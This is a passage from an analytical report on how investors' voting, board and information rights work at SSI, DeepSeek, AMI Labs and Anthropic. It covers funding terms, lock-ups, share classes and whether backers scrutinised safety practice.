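Nvidia's quarterly report doesn't show whether SSI has received the full $5 billion. As of July 26, the day before the announcement, Nvidia had committed to $25 billion of future equity investments, with $18 billion due by the end of January 2027 and the rest over the following three fiscal years. This combined figure covers AI developers, companies that finance infrastructure and other private firms. The commitments are "subject to certain contingencies", so Nvidia pays for some of its stakes in stages and under conditions. If SSI's deal works that way, some of the money may still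 be unpaid.

Nvidia's share of SSI is also unknown, because the companies didn't announce a new valuation. If SSI was still valued at $32 billion before the investment, $5 billion would buy about 13.5% of the company. If it was valued at $100 billion, $5 billion would buy less than 5%.

### Board seats and votes

Nobody has published how many directors SSI's board has, how many seats investors hold, how many votes the founders' shares carry, which decisions need investors' consent or what information investors are entitled to. Sutskever could have the power to outvote his board, as Murati reportedly does, or SSI could have agreed to terms close to those in standard venture contracts.

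Part of this would be easy to check if SSI is a Delaware company. A contributor to the forum LessWrong obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, including the votes needed to change some of the company's governance. SSI's charter would show whether its founders or directors have extra votes, but not what information its investors receive. No copy of it is known to be public.

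SSI's secrecy about its research is not evidence that its investors accepted weak rights, because a fund could have a director who reads all the board papers but cannot discuss them.

### Meta's offer and the loss of a chief executive

Two events in 2025 might have revealed who makes the decisions at SSI. Meta offered to buy the company and SSI declined, according to an earlier report that Globes links to. That summer Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left to join Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, and Sutskever replaced him. Meta soon also recruited people from Thinking Machines after failing to buy that lab.

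First-round investors had a good financial reason to want a sale. Suppose they had bought 20% of SSI for $1 billion and the second round had diluted them to 18.75%. At a valuation of $32 billion, their shares were worth $6 billion on paper, but they could turn that into cash only if someone bought the company or their shares. A sale at around that price would have returned six times their money in under a year. Second-round investors had just paid the higher price and would have gained little from such a sale.

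There is no known report that any investor pressed SSI to accept Meta's offer. The refusal might mean that the founders could ignore their investors, or that the investors agreed with them. Investors who valued a company without a product at $32 billion presumably expected it to become worth far more, and they may have thought the offer too low. The refusal would be evidence about investors' leverage only if many of them were known to have wanted to sell.

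Gross's departure is just as hard to interpret. He was a founder who had been running the company, and he left only months after the second round. No public account describes any investor trying to keep him or having a say in who replaced him. Because Gross also ran NFDG, one of the first investors, he may have kept a financial interest in SSI. There is no public information on whether he did or whether the interest came with any rights.

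### What Nvidia saw before it invested

Nvidia entered the partnership "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", according to the July 2026 announcement. It is the only investor known to have looked at SSI's research before paying for shares. The two companies have not disclosed who at Nvidia saw the work, how long they had, or whether they could run a model themselves or only saw a presentation. Both companies benefit from describing the access as rare, because that makes the research sound valuable and Nvidia's judgment well informed.

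There is no public account of what the earlier investors saw. They may have seen very little, because SSI was three months old when it closed its first round and less than a year old at the second. By July 2026 it had worked for two years on what the companies called a new research direction. Sutskever has described this direction as a study of "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

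Nvidia was already an SSI shareholder by April 2025, and nobody reported any special access then. When it invested far more 15 months later, it saw the research. Nvidia's bargaining position may have improved, or SSI may finally have had results worth showing. SSI emphasized the results, writing on the day of the deal, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

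### Why a chip supplier might see more than a fund

SSI expects the deal to multiply its computing power by ten within 12 months, using Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest generation of AI systems. It has not disclosed its starting point, so the size of the future system is unknown. Nvidia's executives said on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that they expect about $40 billion of revenue for each gigawatt of data centre that uses Vera Rubin. As a rough estimate, if SSI spent $5 billion entirely on Nvidia equipment, it could equip about 125 megawatts. Thinking Machines plans to install at least eight times as much. SSI may well rent the machines from a cloud company instead, in which case the same money would give it more computing power for a shorter time.

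Money alone may not buy these systems quickly. On the August call, Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% in the next fiscal year, said demand would support more, and expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. Nvidia can decide which customers receive scarce machines first, much as a sought-after lab decides which investors receive shares. A lab would therefore find Nvidia harder to replace than a venture fund, which makes it safer for Nvidia to ask awkward questions.

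This would explain why SSI opened its research to Nvidia, but there is no direct evidence for it. The companies announced that Nvidia got access first and invested afterwards. They didn't say that Nvidia had made either its money or its chips conditional on the access.

There are also more ordinary explanations. SSI and Nvidia agreed to work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms, drawing on what SSI has learned about where AI is going. Engineers can hardly tune a large computer for a new kind of training without knowing how that training works. Nvidia agreed to similar joint work with Thinking Machines when it invested in that company. Nvidia also employs people who can judge an unpublished research result, whereas a venture fund might have to use an outside expert whom SSI didn't trust.

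SSI had some bargaining power because it already had a working relationship with Google. The Decoder noted that the deal helps Nvidia compete with Google as a supplier of AI chips, so Nvidia had reason to offer good terms to a well-known lab that used TPUs. It isn't public whether Google could have provided the same tenfold increase, or whether Alphabet asked to see the research. SSI may have been more comfortable with Nvidia because Alphabet runs one of the leading AI labs, but Nvidia is not entirely neutral, since it develops its own family of open models, Nemotron.

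Supplying chips could also give an investor leverage after the funding round closes. The supplier can still delay shipments or put another customer first if it delivers the machines over a year and will probably be asked for more the year after. How far Nvidia could do this to SSI depends on their supply contract, which neither company has published.

The conditions Nvidia has disclosed for its support are commercial. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a data centre site in Ohio that OpenAI will use. In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions, according to Nvidia's quarterly report. Nvidia could also ask for an outside safety test or better protection of model weights, but the published terms of the SSI partnership show no sign that it did.

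### Whether Nvidia examined safety

The announcement describes SSI's research as a route to "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence". *Aligned* means that the system reliably does what its developers intend. The best reason to think Nvidia's review covered safety at all is SSI's claim that it treats safety and capability as a single technical problem. If it does, anyone who studied its methods properly would also have seen some of its safety work.

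But reading about a method is much less than a safety review. A reviewer would also want to know how the company tests for dangerous abilities, how well it protects its model weights from theft, and what result would make it stop a training run or cancel a release. The companies mention no such checks, no outside evaluator and no safety condition attached to the money or the chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, praised Sutskever's past breakthroughs and looked forward to new ones, but did not discuss safety in his published statement. Nvidia may have considered safety, since companies often leave such details out of announcements. Without them, outsiders have no reason to treat the investment as an endorsement of SSI's safety practice.

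Nvidia's incentives are mixed. It earns money when a lab grows, and Globes expects SSI to return much of the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. A lab that paused for several months to investigate a safety problem would probably buy fewer chips in that time. But a serious accident could reduce the value of Nvidia's shares in labs and the demand for its products. Nvidia put $58.1 billion into the stock of AI companies in nine months, and an analyst warned that it is "double exposed" if the boom slows (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). A $5 billion stake in SSI would be less than a tenth of that, so SSI's safety practice may not get much attention from Nvidia's senior managers.

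Those managers have also changed. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Huang had resigned by the time of Nvidia's November results. Neither company has since announced any change to the partnership.

### Pressure for a product, and a release that has not come

In early August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. Globes reported on August 26 that the release could come by early the following week. As of early December, SSI is not known to have released anything.

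Baker's remark suggests that at least one investor knew something about SSI's plans. A weaker clue came in late August, when Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just received access to a new model and called it the most important release of the year. He didn't name the developer, but 机器之心 guessed that it was SSI because Casado's firm is one of its investors. The firm also backs other labs, including Thinking Machines. Even if the guess is right, trying a nearly finished model is no substitute for examining the research before investing.

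Globes also reported the most direct claim about investor influence, an estimate that some of SSI's backers were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It listed Nvidia, Alphabet, Sequoia, Greenoaks and Atreides among the company's investors, but didn't identify who made the estimate or which investors were applying the pressure. If the claim is true, investors were pushing for what SSI had told its first backers not to expect. An August release might have been a response to that pressure, but Sutskever could also have decided for his own reasons that a model was ready, and then changed his mind. SSI has not explained the delay, which could have come from a technical fault, a shortage of computing power or a safety concern.

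Investors might reasonably want to know before a release whether SSI's rumoured model would stay safe as it learns. Experts consulted by Globes believe that SSI has found a way for a model to keep learning after its initial training by updating its own weights as it reads. Most current models keep the same weights until their developer retrains them. Earlier attempts at continuous learning have sometimes made models forget what they knew or lose their safety restraints. The experts think SSI has solved this, but Globes also reports that it is far from certain the company has built a safer model. Either way, such a model would be harder to test, because evaluators normally examine a fixed version and assume that users will get the same one. A model that rewrites its weights could behave differently a week after passing every test.

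## DeepSeek and AMI Labs: a round without votes and a round with ordinary protections

DeepSeek and AMI Labs each closed their first large funding round in 2026, and both founders kept control. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab known for powerful models that anyone can download, reportedly gave most of its investors no vote. AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, the Paris company of former Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, gave its investors ordinary protections.

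### Why DeepSeek took outside money

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. When the lab became famous in early 2025, he turned investors away. He was reportedly reluctant to take money that might stop DeepSeek from giving its models away (Nover, *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report).

Liu's *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital* suggests that higher training costs, stronger competition and the loss of key researchers may have changed his mind. In April 2026, DeepSeek was reportedly seeking at least $300 million at a valuation above $10 billion. By June it had raised about 25 times as much at five times the valuation. The increase suggests strong demand, but no source gives the total investors offered, so it isn't certain that the round was oversubscribed.

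In late April, before the round closed, Liang paid in 5 million yuan of new registered capital, which raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%, according to company-register data cited by Liu. A Ningbo-based partnership held the other 66%. Liang owned most of that partnership, so his effective ownership of the company was 84.3%.

Digitimes' *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* calls the founder's 34% a veto stake because Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles. A shareholder with more than a third can block them alone.

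### How the DeepSeek deal reportedly works

The Information first reported the terms in June 2026, and most other accounts repeat its report. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *China’s DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*.

The deal uses a limited partnership, a legal structure in which one partner makes the decisions and the others supply money and share the profits. Commercial investors paid into a partnership that Liang manages. The partnership owns the stake in DeepSeek, and the investors own only interests in the partnership. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years. The one exception was China's state-owned National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which bought shares in DeepSeek directly, kept its vote and is free to sell.

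A partnership normally votes its shares as its manager decides, so this structure probably adds the investors' votes to Liang's own, whereas non-voting shares would only have removed them.

Liang was also the largest investor in the round. He put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to a source quoted in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The figures for Tencent and the battery maker CATL come from *DeepSeek Funding Round Hits Record $7.4B* (Liyanage, 2026), and the figure for the state fund comes from EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*. The stakes below are estimates that assume the round raised exactly 50 billion yuan and valued DeepSeek at 350 billion yuan including the new money.

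| Investor | Reported contribution | Estimated stake | Who probably casts the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang | 20 billion yuan | 5.7% | Liang |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 2.9% | Liang |
| CATL | 5 billion yuan | 1.4% | Liang |
| State AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 0.3% | The fund |
| All others (the remainder) | 14 billion yuan | 4.0% | Liang |

The valuation comes from a stock-exchange filing described in Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). Jiang's source gave a figure of 400 billion yuan, which would make each stake an eighth smaller.

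Even with ordinary shares, the outside investors would have had less than 9% of the votes between them. Liang's effective ownership after the round would be about 78% if nothing else had changed since April. The lack of votes by itself therefore made little difference to the investors' influence.

The commercial investors lost more by not becoming shareholders. Chinese law entitles shareholders in a limited company to read its board resolutions, the minutes of its shareholder meetings and its financial reports. A limited partner's legal rights cover the partnership's accounts instead, which would show little more than the value of one investment. According to Liyanage, who names no source, they receive financial data and priority in future rounds, but they would have to rely on their contracts for both.

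Liang's large contribution removed another ordinary check. Smaller investors normally benefit from the terms the lead investor negotiates with the founders, but in this round the founder was the lead investor. Tencent, the largest outside investor, contributed half as much as he did. It also develops competing AI models, so Liang had a commercial reason to keep DeepSeek's board papers from it, whatever he thought of investors in general.

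Liang told investors beforehand, at an online meeting in May, that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else, according to a source quoted by Jiang. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that he also said he put basic research ahead of short-term profit and would keep building open models. Nobody has reported that he or the investors raised safety testing.

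### The state fund's vote

The state fund supplied about 2% of the money but got better terms than Tencent, which paid ten times as much. The Chinese government regulates DeepSeek and can help or hinder it in many ways, so Liang had reasons to accept the state as a shareholder that didn't apply to commercial investors. The fund's own rules might also have required it to own shares directly.

The scope of the vote is not public. If the fund has one vote per share, it controls about 0.3% of the votes and cannot block anything. It might also have negotiated a veto or a board seat. In a 2021 precedent, a state-backed company bought 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received a board seat.

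Even without special rights, the fund can use a shareholder's right to read board resolutions. This could be more useful to it than a vote, because if it learned of a decision it disliked, it could tell other parts of the government, which have powers over DeepSeek that don't depend on shares. No known report describes the fund trying to influence a model release, a safety test or any other decision at DeepSeek.

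Liyanage calls the fund the "Big Fund", but that name usually refers to the state's fund for the chip industry. According to Jiang, people had earlier expected the chip fund to lead the round.

### What a five-year lock-up does

DeepSeek's investors would be under a lock-up, a promise not to sell their stakes, until about June 2031. To earn 15% a year, an investor would need its stake to double in value by then.

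An investor's sale of shares can hurt a lab, even though the buyer pays the investor and no money leaves the lab. If a well-known investor sells at a low price, others may offer less in the next round and employees may value their own shares less. A founder might change a decision to prevent such a sale, and a lock-up removes that threat.

In most private companies the threat to sell is weak, because startups usually restrict sales of their shares and an investor may struggle to find a buyer. The lock-up would matter far more if DeepSeek went public, which analysts expected it to do soon, according to *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026). Other shareholders might then be able to sell on any trading day while the partnership's investors waited. The reported terms don't make clear whether a listing would end the lock-up early.

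Liyanage argues that the lock-up protects DeepSeek's research because investors who can't leave can't force quick profits. But investors with no vote had little power to do that anyway. The lock-up is more likely to affect what investors want. If they can't sell until 2031, they have more reason to care about DeepSeek's value in that year than about its sales this year. They would also have more reason to worry about a serious accident before then, though they have few ways to prevent one.

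The investors can still refuse to buy more shares. DeepSeek needs a lot of outside money. According to The Information, its revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was only about $70 million, roughly a hundredth of what it raised in June. By August it was working on a second round. It increased its target twice, Gonzalez reports, and in October it raised nearly $16 billion from leading Chinese technology investors and powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. With that much money on offer, a single investor's refusal would have made little difference.

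### The view from a luggage company

The best contractual evidence about any of DeepSeek's investors comes from Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker. Korrun is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, so it has to disclose investments that private funds can keep quiet. Its *关于全资子公司与专业投资机构共同投资的公告* (2026), a notice dated June 1, describes an agreement for a subsidiary to put 40 million yuan into a new AI investment fund. Korrun did not name DeepSeek then, but Caixin reported that in July it disclosed the subsidiary's indirect investment in DeepSeek through a private-equity fund.

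The fund is separate from Liang's partnership. Eight partners have committed 680 million yuan to it, including 130 million from By-Health, which sells vitamins and supplements. The fund's manager alone chooses the investments, decides when to sell and casts the fund's votes in any company it invests in. Partners with at least half of the interests can call a meeting, but they may not use it to discuss possible investments or control the fund. Korrun told its shareholders that it has no veto over the investment and no representative on the decision-making committee.

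The partners receive an audited report once a year, within 120 days of the year's end. The manager may deliver it later if the company the fund invested in is slow to supply information. If DeepSeek had a safety problem in January 2027, Korrun might not learn of it until spring 2028, and then only if the problem affected the accounts or the manager chose to mention it.

If The Information's account is right, the fund is one of the partners in Liang's partnership. Korrun's money would then pass through its subsidiary, the fund and Liang's partnership before reaching DeepSeek, and any question from Korrun would have to go through the same intermediaries. Korrun's share of DeepSeek would be about 0.01%, so it could expect little influence under any structure.

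Korrun's agreement also shows why limited partners tend to stay passive. They can lose no more than they promised to invest, provided they take no part in running the partnership, so an investor that tried to direct its decisions could lose that protection. Because this condition follows Chinese partnership law, it presumably applies to Tencent and CATL in Liang's partnership too.

### AMI's round

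AMI raised $1.03 billion, a European record for a seed round. French Tech Journal's *AMI*, which is based on the company's filings, reports that at least 67 investors took part and that the company closed the round in two and a half weeks. It describes the investors' rights as standard protections and says the founders kept strong control. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive.

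Investor protections and founder control can easily coexist. In French venture deals, investors commonly get much the same rights as under the model American contracts, and those rights leave founders free to choose research, hire staff and release models.

Having so many investors also weakens any right they hold as a group. If 67 investors had put in equal amounts, about $15 million each, 34 of them would have to agree to reach a majority of the new shares. A few large investors probably hold much more than the rest, which would make a collective veto easier to use but leave the small investors dependent on them.

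The speed of the round is harder to interpret. Filings record formal steps, such as when shareholders approved the new shares and when the money arrived, but investors may have studied the company for months before that. So the two and a half weeks can't be compared directly with a deadline for deciding whether to invest, such as the 48 hours Anthropic reportedly gave investors.

French Tech Journal also found that investors took up only about 94% of the round. It said the reason was most likely technical; a few investors might have missed a paperwork deadline, for example. Still, a round that was not completely filled is weak evidence of oversubscription. The record size and the long list of investors are better evidence of high demand.

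### What company registers reveal

French Tech Journal could count AMI's investors because French companies must file documents when they issue shares, and anyone can download these from the national register. A company must file its statutes, which set out its share classes and their votes, and refile them whenever they change. It must also file the shareholders' decision to issue new shares. If the company reserves those shares for particular investors, the decision often names them and gives the number of shares each may buy.

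A Delaware certificate of incorporation contains much the same information as the statutes, but it doesn't list the buyers of the shares. Many American startups also file a short federal notice called Form D, which gives the amount sold and the number of investors but not their names. A reader of the Delaware certificate might learn that the preferred shareholders can veto a merger, but not whether one fund or 67 investors hold that veto.

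China's register lists a limited company's shareholders and their stakes, which is how reporters noticed Liang's move from 1% to 34%. If it showed the state fund and a partnership managed by Liang as shareholders, that would confirm the outline of the June round as reported, but not the lock-up or the rules inside the partnership.

In all three places, the most important promises about scrutiny can stay private. French investors normally put their information rights, and many of their vetoes, in a shareholders' agreement that the company does not have to file. The American investors' rights agreement is also private. A right to see safety tests would most likely be in one of these contracts, so an investor could have that right even if it does not appear in a public register.

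### Whether law or the founders made the difference

Local custom doesn't seem to explain the contrast. AMI seems to have used the normal terms of its own country, but DeepSeek did not. Jiang calls Liang's leading role in the round unusual, and EMSNow calls the whole transaction unconventional. Limited partnerships are a common way to pool money in China, as Korrun's investment shows, but a company's founder doesn't normally manage one on behalf of its investors.

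Both companies had other legal options. Chinese limited companies can give shareholders votes out of proportion to their capital, so Liang could have weakened his investors' votes without a partnership. Most French startups are simplified joint-stock companies, whose statutes can divide votes in almost any way. If the investors had agreed, AMI's founders could probably have kept much more control than standard terms give them.

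Liang's priorities explain more of the difference. He had refused outside money for years, and when he accepted it, he used a structure that lets him put research before profit and keep releasing open models. But LeCun also kept strong control, so a founder's wish for control can't fully explain it.

Liang was also in a better position to refuse investors a vote. He supplied about 40% of the round himself and owned a hedge fund that had already paid for several well-known models, so he could have dropped an outside investor who insisted on one. AMI was a new company with no such history, and investors who take a bigger risk may insist on more protection.

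Thinking Machines is a partial counterexample to this explanation. Murati's company was also new and depended on outside money, yet she reportedly gained control of its board, so a founder doesn't need a private fortune to get extraordinary terms. AMI's founders may not have wanted such terms, or they may have asked for them and met resistance; the filings show only the final agreement.

There are too few cases, and the companies differ too much in country, size and age, to say how much each factor contributed. But AMI's round is evidence against the idea that investors must give up their ordinary rights to get into a sought-after lab. More than 60 investors put in a total of over $1 billion in a few weeks and kept those rights. The evidence would be stronger if AMI were known to have turned money away.

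## Anthropic: fast rounds, non-voting partners and founder control

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised its largest private rounds in 2026. Investors could study years of its products and published safety reports, while the backers of Thinking Machines and SSI had almost nothing comparable. But so many investors wanted to take part that Anthropic could set a very short deadline and give most of them little say.

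### The 48-hour deadline

In February 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. One unnamed source told the Financial Times that investors had offered up to six times the amount the company sought. At that ratio, Anthropic could refuse most of the money and still fill the round. No comparable figure is known for SSI or DeepSeek.

By late April, investors were offering to buy at a valuation above $900 billion. Anthropic had resisted several earlier proposals and had not accepted any of the new ones, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026). Anthropic then asked investors to submit allocations within 48 hours, according to sources in TechCrunch's *Anthropic potential $900B+ valuation round could happen within two weeks*. The sources expected the company to raise about $50 billion and close the round within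 two weeks. AIToolly's summary of their account, *Anthropic Eyes Historic $900B+ Valuation as Investors Face 48-Hour Allocation Deadline* (2026), is dated 1 May. Garfinkle (2026), in *‘A pressure cooker ready to explode’*, dates the request to late April and says investors had to send the size of their offer.

The deadline applied only to that step. On 12 May, Anthropic was still in early talks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value* (2026). On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. An investor could have used the roughly four weeks between the deadline and the announcement to ask questions, read documents or withdraw.

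Many investors had also begun studying the company long before. Some already held shares and had followed its accounts through earlier rounds. Newcomers could use the models, talk to customers and read the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with major releases. So the 48 hours investors had to commit to a figure are weak evidence of how well they knew the company.

A short deadline can still weaken scrutiny. In two days, a fund cannot hire a specialist to check a lab's security, and a group of investors cannot easily agree on a common demand. An investor that names a large figure before negotiating its rights has also already revealed how much it wants the shares.

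TechCrunch's sources said that several early backers, particularly those who had invested in 2024 or earlier, were skipping the round. The whole $65 billion bought about 6.7% of the company, so a $1 billion investment bought about 0.1%. Garfinkle found that some people who could not get into the round were willing to wire hundreds of thousands of dollars to brokers without verifying that the shares on offer existed.

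### Who held which rights before the listing

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Until then, three groups elected its seven-seat board, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum writer's reading of the company's charter. Common shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chose directors for the other four seats, but had left one empty since May.

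Anthropic created the trust, a body of up to five people, to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trust's power to elect directors came from a special class of stock and grew in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised more money.

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Investors with voting preferred stock chose one director in seven, whereas an investor chooses one in four in NVCA's sample board for an ordinary startup.

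That director once had more power. Under an earlier charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. On a full board of seven, 61% means five votes, so the trust's four directors could not approve such a decision alone if she objected. A private agreement listed the decisions, and outsiders never learned what they were. By October 2026 the charter no longer contained this rule. It still protected investors from dilution if the company issued certain kinds of stock without the director's approval. loops thought the unpublished investors' rights agreement probably gave her further powers.

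The same charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* had earlier found a similar rule, with five days' notice, for sales of stock with at least half of the votes. The trust could then try to stop the transaction through its directors. Standard venture contracts don't give investors this kind of right to hear about a safety-relevant decision, and Anthropic's charter gave it to people who had not invested.

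### What the cloud companies received instead of votes

Amazon and Google supplied Anthropic with money and computing power, and competition authorities examined whether this gave them influence over the company. UK merger law can apply to a minority investor that has "material influence" over a company's policy. Such influence might come from votes, a board seat or the company's dependence on the investor. In September 2024, the UK Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because the companies' UK business fell below the legal thresholds, so it did not decide whether Amazon had influence. In November 2024, the authority concluded that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

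For a January 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff examined the contracts behind Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Depending on the partnership, the cloud companies had rights to be consulted, some rights of control or exclusivity, and access to sensitive technical and business information that others might not get. The staff described many of these terms in general language, so the report leaves unclear what Amazon or Google could learn about Anthropic's safety tests.

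The two inquiries are compatible because a cloud company may be unable to make decisions at a lab and still know more about it than a fund with votes. Its engineers run the lab's computers, and its sales staff resell the models. Amazon's call to the government in June 2026 is an example of how an investor can act without a vote.

### Five classes of stock

In August 2026, Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra votes for the first time, partly to insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve the plan in September. The plan took effect at the listing, so investors presumably used their formal vote on who would control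 the lab to reduce their own voting power. Refusing might have delayed the listing, which promised to make their shares far easier to sell.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | General votes | Special power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
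| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | None | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Votes on certain limited matters | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% | None | None |

Unlike ordinary super-voting shares, the Class F share keeps its voting weight when Anthropic issues more stock. The founders keep 50.1% of the vote however little they own. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and could give away 98% without losing their say over the Class F vote. The share disappears only if the number of founders in their joint company, originally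 seven, stays below three for 90 days.

Investors in technology companies have grown used to such terms. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited by Lichtenberg. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class have slightly lagged. Founder control may not have caused the difference, because the founders who can demand it are those of the most promising companies. Still, these figures give fund managers little financial reason to refuse such terms.

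The final prospectus in November kept the main terms. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article whose byline also credits a bot, cites the prospectus for the same 50.1% founder vote and for four trust directors out of seven. The general vote elects the other three, so the founders can now fill the seat that preferred shareholders used to fill alone.

Anthropic also sold $26 billion of Class N shares privately on the day the listing closed. The buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an affiliate of the chipmaker TSMC. Amazon bought nothing that day but owned 14.6% of the stock from earlier investments, and Google owned 13.4%. Together they owned 28% of the company but could not vote on general matters. If either sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares and gain votes. Such a sale would reduce the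 voting power of every other Class A share but would leave the founders with 50.1% of the vote.

### A shareholder vote and a board election, worked through

Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic commission a yearly outside audit of its safety practice. If there are 1,000 general votes, the founders' Class F share has 501 and the Class A shares together have 499. Suppose 80% of the Class A votes, or 399, support the audit.

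If at least four of the seven founders agree to oppose the audit proposal, they cast all 501 Class F votes against it. With 100 Class A votes also against it, the proposal fails by 601 to 399. If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among the Class A votes, adding 401 for the audit and 100 against, and the proposal passes by 800 to 200. Public shareholders decide the result only when the founders are deadlocked. Even then, the board could probably decline to act, because shareholder proposals at US companies are usually advisory.

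The actual balance favours the founders somewhat more. Each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which count towards the 499. As founders leave, fewer people control the Class F share, and if only three remained, two could direct it.

Who can vote in a board election depends on the seat. Suppose holders of 90% of the Class A votes want to replace Razavi with a computer-security specialist. They have 449 votes, so the founders can elect someone else with their 501. If the same shareholders object to one of the trust's directors, neither they nor the founders can vote on that seat.

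One of the trust's four seats belongs to a "designated" director. When the trust picks or removes this director, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees, unless the removal is for misconduct, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The committee includes Daniela Amodei. Stock exchange rules would normally reserve its seats for independent directors, but Anthropic uses an exemption for companies with a controlling holder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article.

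### How the trust can be overruled

The designated seat may decide who has the majority. The founders can fill three seats with their own votes, and the trust can fill another three without anyone's approval. To fill the designated seat, which is the seventh, the trust needs the consent of either the committee or the employees. This probably explains why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

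The employees' power is also limited. They vote only if the committee objects, and under the reported rule they can accept or reject the trust's candidate but not nominate their own. If they rejected the candidate and the seat stayed empty, the board could split three to three. Before the listing, the chief executive broke such ties. If the new charter keeps that rule, an empty seat would favour Dario Amodei's side.

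Shareholders had an older way to overrule the trust. Lawyers who helped design it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and that this safeguarded their interests. The required supermajority would grow over time, because more powerful technology would need a stronger commitment. Critics objected that Anthropic had not published the thresholds. Depending on the numbers, investors might be able to use the clause only in an emergency or as a routine veto, and the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* took the second possibility seriously. In loops' reading, the charter contained no way to override the trust without the trust's consent, so any such mechanism had to be in the trust's own agreement.

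The founders' new share could change who benefits from such a clause. If the clause still applies, counts general votes and sets a two-thirds threshold, outside shareholders could not reach it alone, because they have at most 49.9% of the votes. They would also need at least a third of the Class A votes, or 70% if the threshold were 85%. In either case, investors would need the founders' support to use a power that once protected them from the trust.

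### The argument for keeping investors weak

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Directors who give up profit for safety can therefore defend that choice in court. But this protection does little for directors whom shareholders can replace at the next annual meeting, which is the best argument for weak investor rights.

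Investors and the public might disagree about when to release a model. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or about $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would raise revenue by 20%, a one-month delay for more tests would cost about $1.1 billion in revenue. Suppose the tests would also prevent $300 million of expected losses to Anthropic and $5 billion of expected harm to others. Someone who cared only about the company's returns would release the model now, while someone who counted the harm to everyone would wait. If return-seeking investors chose the board, they could insist on the release.

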